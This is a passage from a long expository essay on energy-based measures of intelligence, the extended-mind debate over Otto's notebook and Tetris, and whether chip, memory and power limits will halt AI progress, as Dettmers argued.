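Erasures and FLOP count different things, so dividing the brain's 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures by 10¹⁵ FLOP does not show that the brain wastes all but one part in 6.7 million of its energy. Adding two 16-bit numbers and discarding the originals turns 32 bits into about 16, so it loses about 16 bits. If the computer keeps one of the originals, the addition need not lose anything, because subtracting that number from the sum recovers the other. A computer can also erase a gigabyte without doing any arithmetic.

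Real chips lose far more than 16 bits per addition, since each gate inside the adder discards its own inputs and each wire gives off heat. These losses come from how engineers build chips. Frank points out that a network of logic gates could in principle pass from its old state to its new one in a single slow step, without a separate minimum energy loss for each gate. So even the number of gates doesn't determine the minimum energy.

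Suppose that each FLOP on 16-bit numbers must erase roughly 16 bits. Then 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would require at least 50 millionths of a watt at body temperature. The brain uses about 400,000 times as much. That ratio indicates how much physics would allow efficiency to improve, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a working brain or computer that is more efficient.

The brain uses much of its energy for things other than computing. In a 2021 paper, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, which covers sending electrical pulses along nerve fibres and releasing the chemicals that pass signals on. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other regions, the upkeep of cells, losses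 in turning sugar into usable fuel, and similar uses. They also estimated that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the lowest possible energy.

That 0.1 watts isn't comparable to a chip's full 1,000 watts, because chips also use a great deal of energy to move data. A fair comparison would include communication in both figures or in neither. Still, the split between computation and communication suggests where to save energy, since a brain or chip with shorter connections could do the same computing with much less energy.

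### How close the brain is to its limits

Cannell used arguments about communication to reach a much stronger conclusion, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency for its size. If brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows, he reasoned, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched them, and a machine that improved its own hardware might make those gains quickly. But if brains are already near the limit, AI will have used up most of the available improvement by the time it equals a person.

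He had three main reasons. First, he argued that a bit that uses only kT ln 2 of energy is useless in practice because random jostling flips it about half the time, and that a reliable bit needs up to about 50 times as much. Second, he modelled a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use the Landauer energy to copy the bit from its neighbour. That gives at least 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) to send one bit one millimetre, which is close to what real chips use, and up to about a watt for all the wiring in the brain. Third, he treated each signal at a synapse, the junction where neurons pass signals to one another, as a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision, carried out by a crowd of charged particles. That added another 0.1 to 1 watts. He estimated that the whole brain uses about 10 watts, so there seemed to be little energy left to save.

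*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to each of these points. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a well-designed device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only kT ln 2 has to turn into heat. The minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), whereas Cannell's synapses need about 6,000. Moving a bit doesn't have to use energy the way erasing it does, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

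The most concrete test concerned wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that a small prize contest on Cannell's claim drew more than 100 comments, and describes the winning ones. In one of them, a commenter followed a suggestion by Ege Erdil and calculated the losses in 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. The cable turns 906 milliwatts of a one-watt signal into heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum.

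Steven Byrnes, another winner, disputed the picture of a wire as a chain. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, he argued, the voltage rises along the whole length at practically the same moment. Neighbouring segments therefore never hold different bits, so nothing has to be erased to make them agree.

Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people can build now and the kind the brain is. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. He pointed out that hardly anyone works on reversible computers and that engineers do not agree that they are practical.

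This concession narrows the claim a good deal, from a limit that the second law would impose on every future design to one that applies only to conventional designs. The cable example shows that the obstacle is engineering rather than thermodynamics, but it doesn't show that anyone could make chip wiring 100 times better, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to put inside a chip. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, began the contest sympathetic to Cannell and ended it much more sceptical. Cannell may still be right that brains are hard to beat with anything like present methods, and his argument that speed takes energy doesn't depend on the disputed model of wires. On his figures, a brain-like machine that ran 1,000 times as fast would need 10,000 watts instead of 10.

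### Learning and control per joule

FLOP and erasures measure a system's internal activity. Connecting energy with intelligence also requires deciding what the system should accomplish with that energy. Takahashi and Hayashi propose one answer for learning and another for control.

Their measure of learning is epiplexity per joule, where "epiplexity" means the amount of structure in the environment that a system has captured in its memory. Suppose a robot is in one of 16 equally likely mazes and explores until it knows which. It has learned log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If that took 2 joules, it learned 2 bits per joule. In general,

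$$\eta_{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{I(W^{\text{post}}; Z \mid W^{\text{pre}})}{E}$$

- Z is the hidden structure of the environment, here the identity of the maze.
- W is the system's internal state, before ("pre") and after ("post") it learns.
- I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The vertical bar means that only what was not already in memory counts.
- E is the energy used.

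Memorising the pattern of scratches on the maze walls would not add to the score, unless the scratches helped to identify the maze.

Empowerment per joule measures a system's control relative to the energy it uses. A system's empowerment is the largest number of bits that its choice of actions can convey to what its sensors detect some time later. A robot that can reliably reach any of 8 distinguishable places within a minute has an empowerment of 3 bits over that minute, and a robot whose wheels have come off has none. Takahashi and Hayashi look for the mix of actions that gives the most bits per joule of expected energy use.

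Empowerment describes the whole machine, including its wheels and sensors, and Takahashi and Hayashi say it is not meant to score the program controlling it. A robot has the same empowerment whether its program is clever or stupid, although a stupid program will make worse use of it. The measure is therefore closer to physical capability than to intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, so it is sensible to report empowerment and intelligence separately.

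### Where to draw the boundary

Takahashi and Hayashi show with a short proof that either number means little unless we specify which energy to count. Their example is XOR, which takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a system needs to learn 4 bits from its environment, say 1011, and its memory starts blank, at 0000. It XORs each memory bit with the matching environment bit and stores the result in memory. XOR with 0 leaves a bit unchanged, so the memory now holds 1011, and the system has learned all 4 bits without erasing anything. Applying XOR again returns the memory to 0000, so the step is reversible, and a slow enough machine could do it while releasing arbitrarily little heat. The number of bits learned per joule therefore has no upper limit.

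The four memory cells had to be blank before learning began. If they previously held unknown data, erasing them took at least 4 kT ln 2 of energy, which a calculation covering only the learning step leaves out. When the calculation includes preparing the memory, the Landauer limit applies again, and at room temperature no system that keeps reusing its memory can learn more than about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

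Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report the boundary, the time taken, the power used when idle and several other choices along with any score. They illustrate this with two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million adjustable numbers and one with a billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger model predicts text better, and would need about 450 million fewer bits to encode a billion tokens of test text. They estimate that training it used 4.4 billion more joules, so the larger model saved about 0.1 bits on that text for each extra joule of training.

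That number depends heavily on convention. It is based on an assumed efficiency for the chips, not on measured electricity use, and the amount of test text is arbitrary. With a trillion tokens instead of a billion, the same two models would have scored 100 bits per joule. Two researchers who use the same text and the same accounting rules can compare their results, but comparing the figure with the Landauer limit would be meaningless.

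### Scores per watt

A simpler approach takes an existing test of ability and divides the score by power. Elija Perrier's watts-per-intelligence, proposed in 2025, instead divides power by intelligence, so a lower number is better. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) describes the measure as combining a score for intelligent behaviour, taken from earlier work, with theoretical minimums for the energy of computing. Any fault in the score therefore carries over to the ratio.

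Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues made a practical version of this measure in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), dividing a model's accuracy by the power it drew. They tested more than 20 language models small enough to run on a personal computer, using eight kinds of chip and a million real questions. The models could answer 88.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of about 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Data-centre chips achieved at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of personal-computer chips running the same models.

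These results are useful for working out which questions a laptop can handle without a data centre. But the ratio of accuracy to power gives odd results as a measure of intelligence. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly on 300 watts gets 0.3 points of accuracy per watt, while one that answers 30% correctly on 10 watts gets 3, which is ten times as high even though it is wrong most of the time. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a system with little accuracy left to gain can still improve its ratio by cutting power. Watts also measure how fast a system uses energy, so a machine that takes ten times as long over each answer can get the same score while using ten times the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also recorded energy and delay, which helps with that problem.

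### Counting only what is useful

Djordjevic, the founder of a company that develops AI infrastructure tools, objects to energy measures for a different reason. Crystals and hurricanes also use energy to build up order, but nobody calls them intelligent. He wants to count only "useful structure", meaning information in a system's memory that helps it predict or control what its survival or goals depend on. He measures efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while gaining it. He separately scores adaptive reach, the share of environments in which the system succeeds.

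In his toy example, three agents each see two bits, only one of which determines the right action, and practise eight times. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises every combination, and the third memorises only the irrelevant bit.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Minimal erasures used | Useful bits per erasure | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
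| Memorises all combinations | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents perform equally well in practice, and their performance differs only in new environments with more irrelevant bits. A measure that counted everything in memory would have ranked the second agent above the first. But the energy figures come from Djordjevic's assumption that a larger memory needs three erasures per round instead of two, so the example illustrates the definition without testing it. He suggests ways to test it, such as checking whether useful structure predicts performance on new tasks better than a model's size does. He acknowledges that estimating useful structure in a large language model is an unsolved problem.

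Takahashi and Hayashi's measure of learning can already exclude irrelevant facts if the test's designer leaves them out of Z. Djordjevic adds the requirement that the designer make this choice and base it on a goal. This makes the measure less neutral, because someone has to say what the system is for.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2025) instead puts physical results in the numerator. It defines intelligence as the goal-directed work that a system brings about for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. This work includes indirect consequences, such as what a large automated machine does after the system flips the bit that starts it. The definition subtracts whatever would have happened anyway, so a bystander gets no credit for an avalanche. But a program that sends the command "lift" to a tower crane brings about far more work than the same program sending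 it to a toy crane, though the thinking is identical. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to separate intelligence from physical means.

### Efficiency and ability

One objection to all these ratios is that they measure efficiency rather than ability. A pocket calculator uses almost no power and does sums perfectly, but it cannot plan a journey. If a surgeon's brain needed twice as much energy as anyone else's, no patient would think her less intelligent. Legg and Hutter wanted a separate name for efficiency for much the same reason.

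Several proponents of energy measures largely agree. Takahashi and Hayashi describe theirs as a way to report efficiency rather than a universal score of intelligence. Djordjevic notes that a trained system that has stopped learning gains no useful structure, so its efficiency in his sense is zero, however capable it is. He therefore keeps adaptive reach separate from efficiency.

Measuring energy use lets us rank two systems when they are equally able, or when one is abler and uses less energy. If two programs play chess equally well and one uses a tenth of the energy, that one is better by any standard that counts energy. If the stronger player also uses more energy, no ratio can settle which is better, because that depends on how much an extra win is worth to whoever pays for the electricity. A plot of ability against energy would keep the information that a single ratio loses.

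Another problem with comparing people and machines is that there is no obvious limit to what energy should be counted for either. By the age of 20, a person's brain has used about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules, which is more than the 7.3 × 10⁹ joules that Takahashi and Hayashi estimate for training the larger Pythia model, though the person can do far more than the model. But the figure for the brain leaves out the energy used by the person's body, parents and teachers, and by the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. A trained model, meanwhile, can be copied any number of times without being trained again.

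A system's energy use determines how much thinking a given supply of power can support. Suppose that two systems plan surgeries equally well and equally fast, but one uses 20 watts and the other 2,000. A hospital with 10,000 watts to spare could run 500 copies of the first but only five of the second. The extra copies would be valuable if the hospital had hundreds of surgeries to plan, but nearly useless for a single case too difficult for any of them to solve.

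## The case that thinking is partly done by acting

Anyone who scores a thinker, whether by Legg and Hutter's formula or by energy use, must first decide what counts as part of the thinker. People count on their fingers, sketch diagrams and shuffle Scrabble tiles to find words, which makes the skull a less obvious boundary than it looks. Hardly anyone disputes the weak thesis that such actions help thinking. The strong thesis is that some actions, and some objects outside the body, are literally parts of thinking.

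### Turning a piece to see where it fits

The best-known evidence comes from the video game Tetris. Pieces made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can rotate a piece by a quarter-turn, move it sideways or drop it, and tries to fill whole rows, which then disappear. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, chose the game partly because it gives players little time. A piece falls one square every 200 milliseconds at first and every 100 later, so good players ought to avoid wasted moves.

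They recorded the timing of every key press and separately tested some players' mental rotation. They also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that played the way standard theories of skill describe. It registered the image, recognised the piece and the outline of the pile, chose where to put the piece, worked out the shortest series of key presses to get it there, and only then acted. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), an earlier report on the research, used data from more than 30 players.

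If people played like RoboTetris, they would rotate a piece only as many times as its final position required. A piece with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Players averaged more than that, and they also turned the other shapes more than necessary. They also began rotating too early to have finished planning. Most rotation started after 400 to 600 milliseconds, but some started within 100, before the whole piece was on the screen.

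Kirsh and Maglio proposed that some of the extra moves made thinking easier. They called an action *pragmatic* if its main purpose is to bring the player physically closer to a goal, and *epistemic* if its main purpose is to reduce what the player has to remember, the number of mental steps, or the chance of a mistake. Tying a string round a finger as a reminder is an epistemic action. They thought it unlikely that players were just acting on hasty guesses and then correcting them, because a player who turns a piece too far needs one to three more key presses, which take between 75 and 750 milliseconds, so skilled players should have learned to wait.

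A theory of planning can account for such moves if it describes each state by both the physical situation and what the player knows. Moving a piece left and then back restores the physical situation exactly, but the player may know more than before.

Two habits are hard to explain any other way. The first is rotating a piece as it starts to appear, when several shapes can look alike. This brings the hidden part into view 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did it more often when neither the visible part nor its column on the screen showed which shape it was, though none of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns. The second habit occurred in about 1% of drops, when players first moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count columns. Moving a piece away from its target cannot be a step towards the target. Intermediate players usually dropped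 pieces from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 when they had made this check. For experts the figures were about 16 and 20. Columns are harder to judge from high up, so the check is more useful there.

The most quoted numbers from the study are weaker evidence. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that a physical quarter-turn takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button, while a mental one takes 800 to 1,200. The mental figure comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. Their answers took longer the more the shapes differed in orientation, but the times also included recognising the shapes, comparing them and pressing a button. For L-shaped pieces, the times rose in a roughly straight line from no rotation to a half-turn, within a range of only 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. A quarter-turn therefore added at most about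 350 milliseconds, not much more than the 300 needed to choose and press the button. Turning the piece on the screen may still save memory and attention, but the gain in speed could be small.

How much a thinker gains from such actions depends partly on how fast it can calculate. A program that could rotate shapes instantly in memory would gain nothing by turning a piece already in full view. It would still benefit from turning a half-hidden piece, because two different pieces can look identical when partly hidden, and the program can't calculate which one is falling. Faster calculation therefore reduces the value of actions that save calculation, but not of actions that obtain missing information.

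### Robots without a central model

In the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building robots that had no central plan like the one in RoboTetris. A conventional robot of the time used its sensors to construct a map, planned a route on the map and then moved. Brooks instead built his robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors fairly directly to motors. In one early robot, the lowest layer kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but if a higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

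A later robot from the same laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. One behaviour drove it towards things shaped like tables, and another lined it up with things shaped like cans. Its parts exchanged almost no messages. Instead, the arm reached out when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

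Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again has little need to remember where the chair was. This works as long as the sensors can detect the relevant facts, which they often can when the task is collecting cans but rarely can when it is planning next month's surgery. Each behaviour also involved some computing inside the robot. Brooks's robots showed that some competent action needs no central model, which is a weaker claim than that the robot's surroundings did part of its thinking.

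The engineer Tad McGeer removed the controller altogether. In 1990 he described a machine that walks down a gentle slope with no computer and no motors driving its stride. While one leg supports the machine, the other swings forward like a pendulum. If the legs have suitable lengths, weights and feet, a small stumble dies away over the next few steps without anything sensing or correcting it. Gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot lands. A 10-kilogram walker on a slope that falls 2.5 centimetres per metre receives about 2.5 joules for every metre it travels.

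Well-built legs therefore leave a controller with less to calculate. But McGeer's walker cannot stop at the edge of a hole, choose where to go or set off across a level floor. Its legs time each step, but something else would still have to make the decisions.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) used Tetris to argue for the strong thesis. The idea was originally Clark's. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, Chalmers recalls that Clark handed him a short article in March 1995 that already contained the Tetris comparison.

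They imagine people who have to judge whether a shape on a screen fits a socket. One person turns the shape in her head, while another can press a button that turns it on the screen. A third lives in the future and has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Turning the shape in the head is part of thinking.
2. Turning it with the implant is also part of thinking.
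3. The button and computer do the same job as the implant, only outside the head.
4. Being outside the head cannot by itself disqualify a process, because whether thinking stops at the skull is the question at issue.
5. So turning the shape on the screen is part of thinking.

The general rule behind this is the parity principle. If we would readily count a process as part of thinking when it happens in someone's head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere.

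Clark and Chalmers judge whether a resource is part of thinking by whether it is reliably available. A critic might object that real thinking uses only what a person can take everywhere. Clark and Chalmers agree that the portable brain is worth studying in its own right, but an engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can count on it about as well as on his memory, which also fails when he is asleep or drunk.

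A second argument extends the claim from processes to beliefs:

1. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. The notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.
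4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

If this is right, two people could have identical brains and different beliefs. A twin of Otto, physically the same from the skin inwards, might have written down 51st Street by mistake. He would then believe the museum was there and walk to the wrong place.

The argument counts information a person could look up as a belief only if the person relies on it much as Otto relies on his notebook. He nearly always consults the notebook before acting when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. A guidebook that someone consults once doesn't meet these conditions, and for most people neither does the internet.

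The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Clark and Chalmers say that people should use the word "belief" in this way, not that they ordinarily do, because it gives simpler explanations. For example, we can say that Otto went to 53rd Street because he believed the museum was there, without mentioning the notebook every time. The conclusion is therefore partly a proposal about how to classify things. Someone who thinks that a memory must also be stored and recalled in a certain way can reject the premise without disputing anything about what Otto does.

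### Coupled to a process, or part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defended that response in *The bounds of cognition* (2001). They accept the parity principle and agree that the skull has no special status. They also point out that some bodily processes cross the skin. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and digest it before sucking it up, so part of their digestion happens inside another animal. Adams and Aizawa argue only that, as a matter of fact, no human thinking has yet spread outside the brain in this way.

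Their main objection is that two things can be coupled, or closely affect each other, without one being part of the other. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls but is not part of it. When a gardener cuts a branch with shears, the contraction of her muscles does not spread into the blades. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that an object is part of someone's mind because they interact with it in the right way. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

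Adams and Aizawa argue that we need a test of which processes count as thinking before we can decide what belongs to a mind. They suggest two conditions. Thinking has to involve states whose meaning does not come from convention, as the meaning of printed words does, and it has to consist of the kinds of process that psychologists find in brains. Otto's notes fail the first condition because they are ordinary writing. The shapes on the Tetris screen also fail it, because they are the blocks the player has to fit, not representations of them. Otto and Inga differ on the second condition, because he turns pages and reads to find the address, while she recalls it with an ability he has lost. Adams and Aizawa also object that the story of the implant leaves out how it works. Depending on the missing details, the implant could resemble mental rotation or the button, but not both.

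In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answered the joke about the pencil. A single nerve cell in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does, so a pencil could also be part of such a system even though it cannot think. He added that only reliable, trusted and easily available resources qualify, so not every kind of coupling was meant to be enough.

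Clark imagined Martians whose brains can store pictures of printed text and read them later. Most people would count this store as part of the Martians' minds, although the words in it get their meaning from convention. When Otto reads his notebook, the process also includes brain states whose meaning does not come from convention. Clark saw no reason to require this of every part of the process.

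Menary (2010) replies differently in *The holy grail of cognitivism*. He says that supporters of the extended mind claim that certain processes spanning brain, body and surroundings are themselves processes of thinking, and that they offer research on such systems as evidence. On his account, they do not start with a complete mind in the head and then attach a pencil to it. He also complains that Adams and Aizawa never explain how to tell a cause of thinking from a part of it, and that they have no worked-out theory of meaning to support their test. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against both objections, so the dispute was still active nearly 20 years after it began.

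Clark's nerve cell example is a good answer to the pencil objection, but it doesn't establish that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. That depends largely on how detailed a description of "the same job" has to be. If a robot's computer calculated when to swing each leg, many people would count the calculation as part of the robot's control system. McGeer's walker gets the same swing from the weight and length of its legs. If we describe the job loosely, the legs do what the computer does, and under the parity principle they would be part of the control system, but a detailed description shows them doing something quite different. Neither the principle nor the objection to it settles which description to use.

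### What the experiments can decide

The Tetris results support the weak thesis well, especially the early rotations and the trips to the wall. Critics accept this thesis too. Adams and Aizawa, for example, say that people use pencil and paper because it is usually a faster and more reliable way to multiply.

The same results cannot establish the strong thesis, because both theses predict the same behaviour. The player will press the button at the same moments whether she and the button think together or she merely uses it to help her think, so better timing data wouldn't show which description is right.

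If psychologists found laws of memory that held equally for brains and notebooks, they would have a scientific reason to treat the two as one kind of thing. Adams and Aizawa expect no such laws, because tools work in so many different ways. The known differences support their view. A person who hears a list of 20 words usually recalls the first and last ones best, whereas a notebook preserves the middle ones just as well. Menary can point to researchers who successfully model brain, body and surroundings as a single system. But an engineer may need to model a car and the road together to predict a skid, even though the road isn't part of the car.

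The strong thesis is therefore unproven, and may never be provable if it is largely a choice about how to use words. Even if true, it would not show that thinking needs a body, since a program can keep its notes in a file.

### Whose ability has been measured?

The boundary does matter when someone gives a test. Adams and Aizawa begin their paper with the problem of multiplying 347 by 957. A person who does it mentally has to remember each carried digit, keep the columns straight and keep track of the steps. A person using paper can write most of this down instead of remembering it, but has to see and write. A calculator does nearly all the arithmetic. All three methods give 332,079, but they test different abilities.

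Changing the conditions can also change who does better. Suppose Ann gets 60% of such sums right in her head and 80% on paper, while Ben gets 40% in his head and 90% on paper. Ann has a better memory for numbers, and Ben makes better use of paper. Once we have those four figures, we learn nothing more by asking which of them is "really" better at multiplication.

Legg and Hutter's formula has the same ambiguity. An examiner could treat Otto's notebook as part of the agent, so that Otto has it in every environment, or as part of the environment, so that he has it only in environments that contain it. His walk to the museum would be the same either way, but his total score would probably differ.

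The purpose of the test can determine where to draw the line. A doctor measuring how far Otto's disease has progressed has to take the notebook away, but a friend who wants to know whether he will turn up at the museum should let him keep it. Even people who reject Clark and Chalmers' conclusion can use their conditions here, because a test that allows a tool predicts everyday performance only if the person will have the tool and use it when needed.

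Sometimes the ability doesn't belong to one person. Adams and Aizawa describe Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on an American warship, in which he analysed the whole bridge team as a unit. Testing one sailor alone would show what that sailor knows, but might be a poor guide to whether the team can work out the ship's position.

Testers who allow a tool as powerful as a calculator or a search engine should also give it to a beginner. If the beginner does as well as the expert, the score mostly measures the tool. The same check works for computer programs. A researcher comparing two language models should test both without tools and then with the same tools. A company deciding which to buy should test each with the tools the model will have at work.

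## Will limits on chips and power stop AI progress?

An AI system needs chips and electricity whether it answers questions or steers a robot, so AI progress could stall if chips stopped improving or power ran short. Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that this was about to happen. He specialises in running AI models with fewer bits per number, so he knows the hardware well. By November 2026 there was enough data to check several of his predictions.

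### The argument of "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

The essay ranges over chips, physics, economics and robots, but its main argument has five premises:

1. Computing involves moving data as well as doing arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper faster than memory does, so moving data becomes the main cost.
2. Steady ("linear") progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources.
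3. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, used to provide much of that growth by getting better. Their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and since then they have gained only from one-off features, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4.
4. Companies therefore have to pay for further progress with exponentially growing spending. They can do so for one or perhaps two more years before it becomes physically infeasible.
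5. A true AGI would also do physical work, but people who forecast AGI leave out both that work and the resources it takes.

Dettmers concludes that AGI as people usually conceive of it will not happen. He also thinks a superintelligence could not improve itself without limit, because it would face the same diminishing returns.

Dettmers expected scaling to end by late 2026 or late 2027, and improvements to whole racks of chips to run out at about the same time. The claim about definitions has no date, and it could be true even if chips kept improving for a century.

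### The cost of moving data

Dettmers is largely right about the limits on moving data. A processor has a little memory next to its arithmetic circuits and more further away. He points out that the larger memories are slower because signals have to travel further. Moving data further also uses more energy. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimated in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory used well over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

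Dettmers writes that the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a plain wire on a chip, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. But engineers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to the length.

Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* summarises a study of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory took about four years to double. At those rates, arithmetic would become 20 times as fast in ten years, but memory would improve less than sixfold.

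An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 600 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one such number from its main memory. This matters less in training, because a chip that multiplies two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers uses each number 1,000 times, so it can fetch a number once and keep it close by. But when a chatbot writes one word for one user, the chip uses each of the model's stored numbers for only one multiplication and one addition, which would leave more than 99% of an H100's arithmetic capacity idle. Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each number it fetches for all of them.

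In a forum comment, tim_dettmers called 3D memory, which stacks storage in several layers, almost uneconomic because so much of it came out faulty. Engineers made it work, and AI chips now depend on it, but it is expensive. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the chips' component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Data movement can still improve quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips, so better memory and connections probably explain much of the difference.

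### Calories and the size of brains

Dettmers also compares computers to brains. He claims that a primate's number of neurons can be predicted with 99% accuracy from its average calorie intake, and that human brains cannot get any bigger because a pregnant woman could not feed a larger one. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit and that digital computers are close to theirs.

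In 2011, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that neurons use about the same energy in several species of rodents and primates, roughly 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain would therefore need about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons in human evolution* (2012) that a human living on raw food would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. They suggested that cooking removed this limit. Alianda Cornélio and colleagues disagree in *Human brain expansion during evolution is independent of fire control and cooking* (2016).

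The trade-off in that title contradicts the claim of 99% accuracy, because a primate can spend the same calories on a large body or a large brain. Gorillas are much heavier than people but have well under half as many neurons. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (Pontzer et al., 2016) also found that people use about 400 more kilocalories a day than chimpanzees and bonobos, after adjusting for body size, so the energy budget changed during evolution too.

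The claim about pregnancy has better evidence. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth et al., 2012) proposes that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply, and not just because its head is about to outgrow the birth canal. People can sustain only about 2 to 2.5 times their resting energy use for months, and late pregnancy comes close to this limit. *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure* (Thurber et al., 2019) traces a similar limit in endurance athletes to how much food the gut can absorb.

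But this limits how much a fetus can grow before birth, not how big an adult brain can get. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and after birth other people can help feed the child. Mothers of twins support two fetal brains, though twins tend to be born earlier and smaller. For an adult with enough food, 10% more neurons would take about 50 extra kilocalories a day, or half a banana. Neuron count is also a poor guide to intelligence across species, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.

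Even a firm limit on brains would imply little about computers, whose energy supply is not restricted to what one body can digest. The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains.

### Steady progress and exponential resources

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The computing used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This is the pattern Dettmers describes, in which exponential growth in resources produces linear progress.

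However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. For example, a system might be able to do tasks that take a person one hour, then two hours a year later, and four hours a year after that. On a test that counts doublings, it would gain one point a year, but someone using it for work would see the length of the tasks it can do grow exponentially.

New ideas can also change how much progress the same resources produce. The 14-point trend began when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained only about 6 points a year. Dettmers accepts that independent ideas can have large effects but thinks most ideas in a mature field refine earlier ones. Reasoning models seem to be an exception.

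Dettmers wrote that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau. Eleven months later, the index was still rising at the same rate.

### Better chips, better algorithms and more money

Progress in AI could continue even if chips stopped improving, because companies can buy more chips and researchers can find better methods. So only the first three rows of this table test his claim about GPUs.

| Measure | Change in a year | Main cause |
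|---|---|---|
| Speed of leading chips on 16-bit numbers | 1.36 times as fast | Better chips |
| Performance per watt of leading chips | 1.4 times as high | Better chips |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 1.49 times as high | Better chips |
| Computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard | About a third as much | Better algorithms |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5 times as high | More spending |
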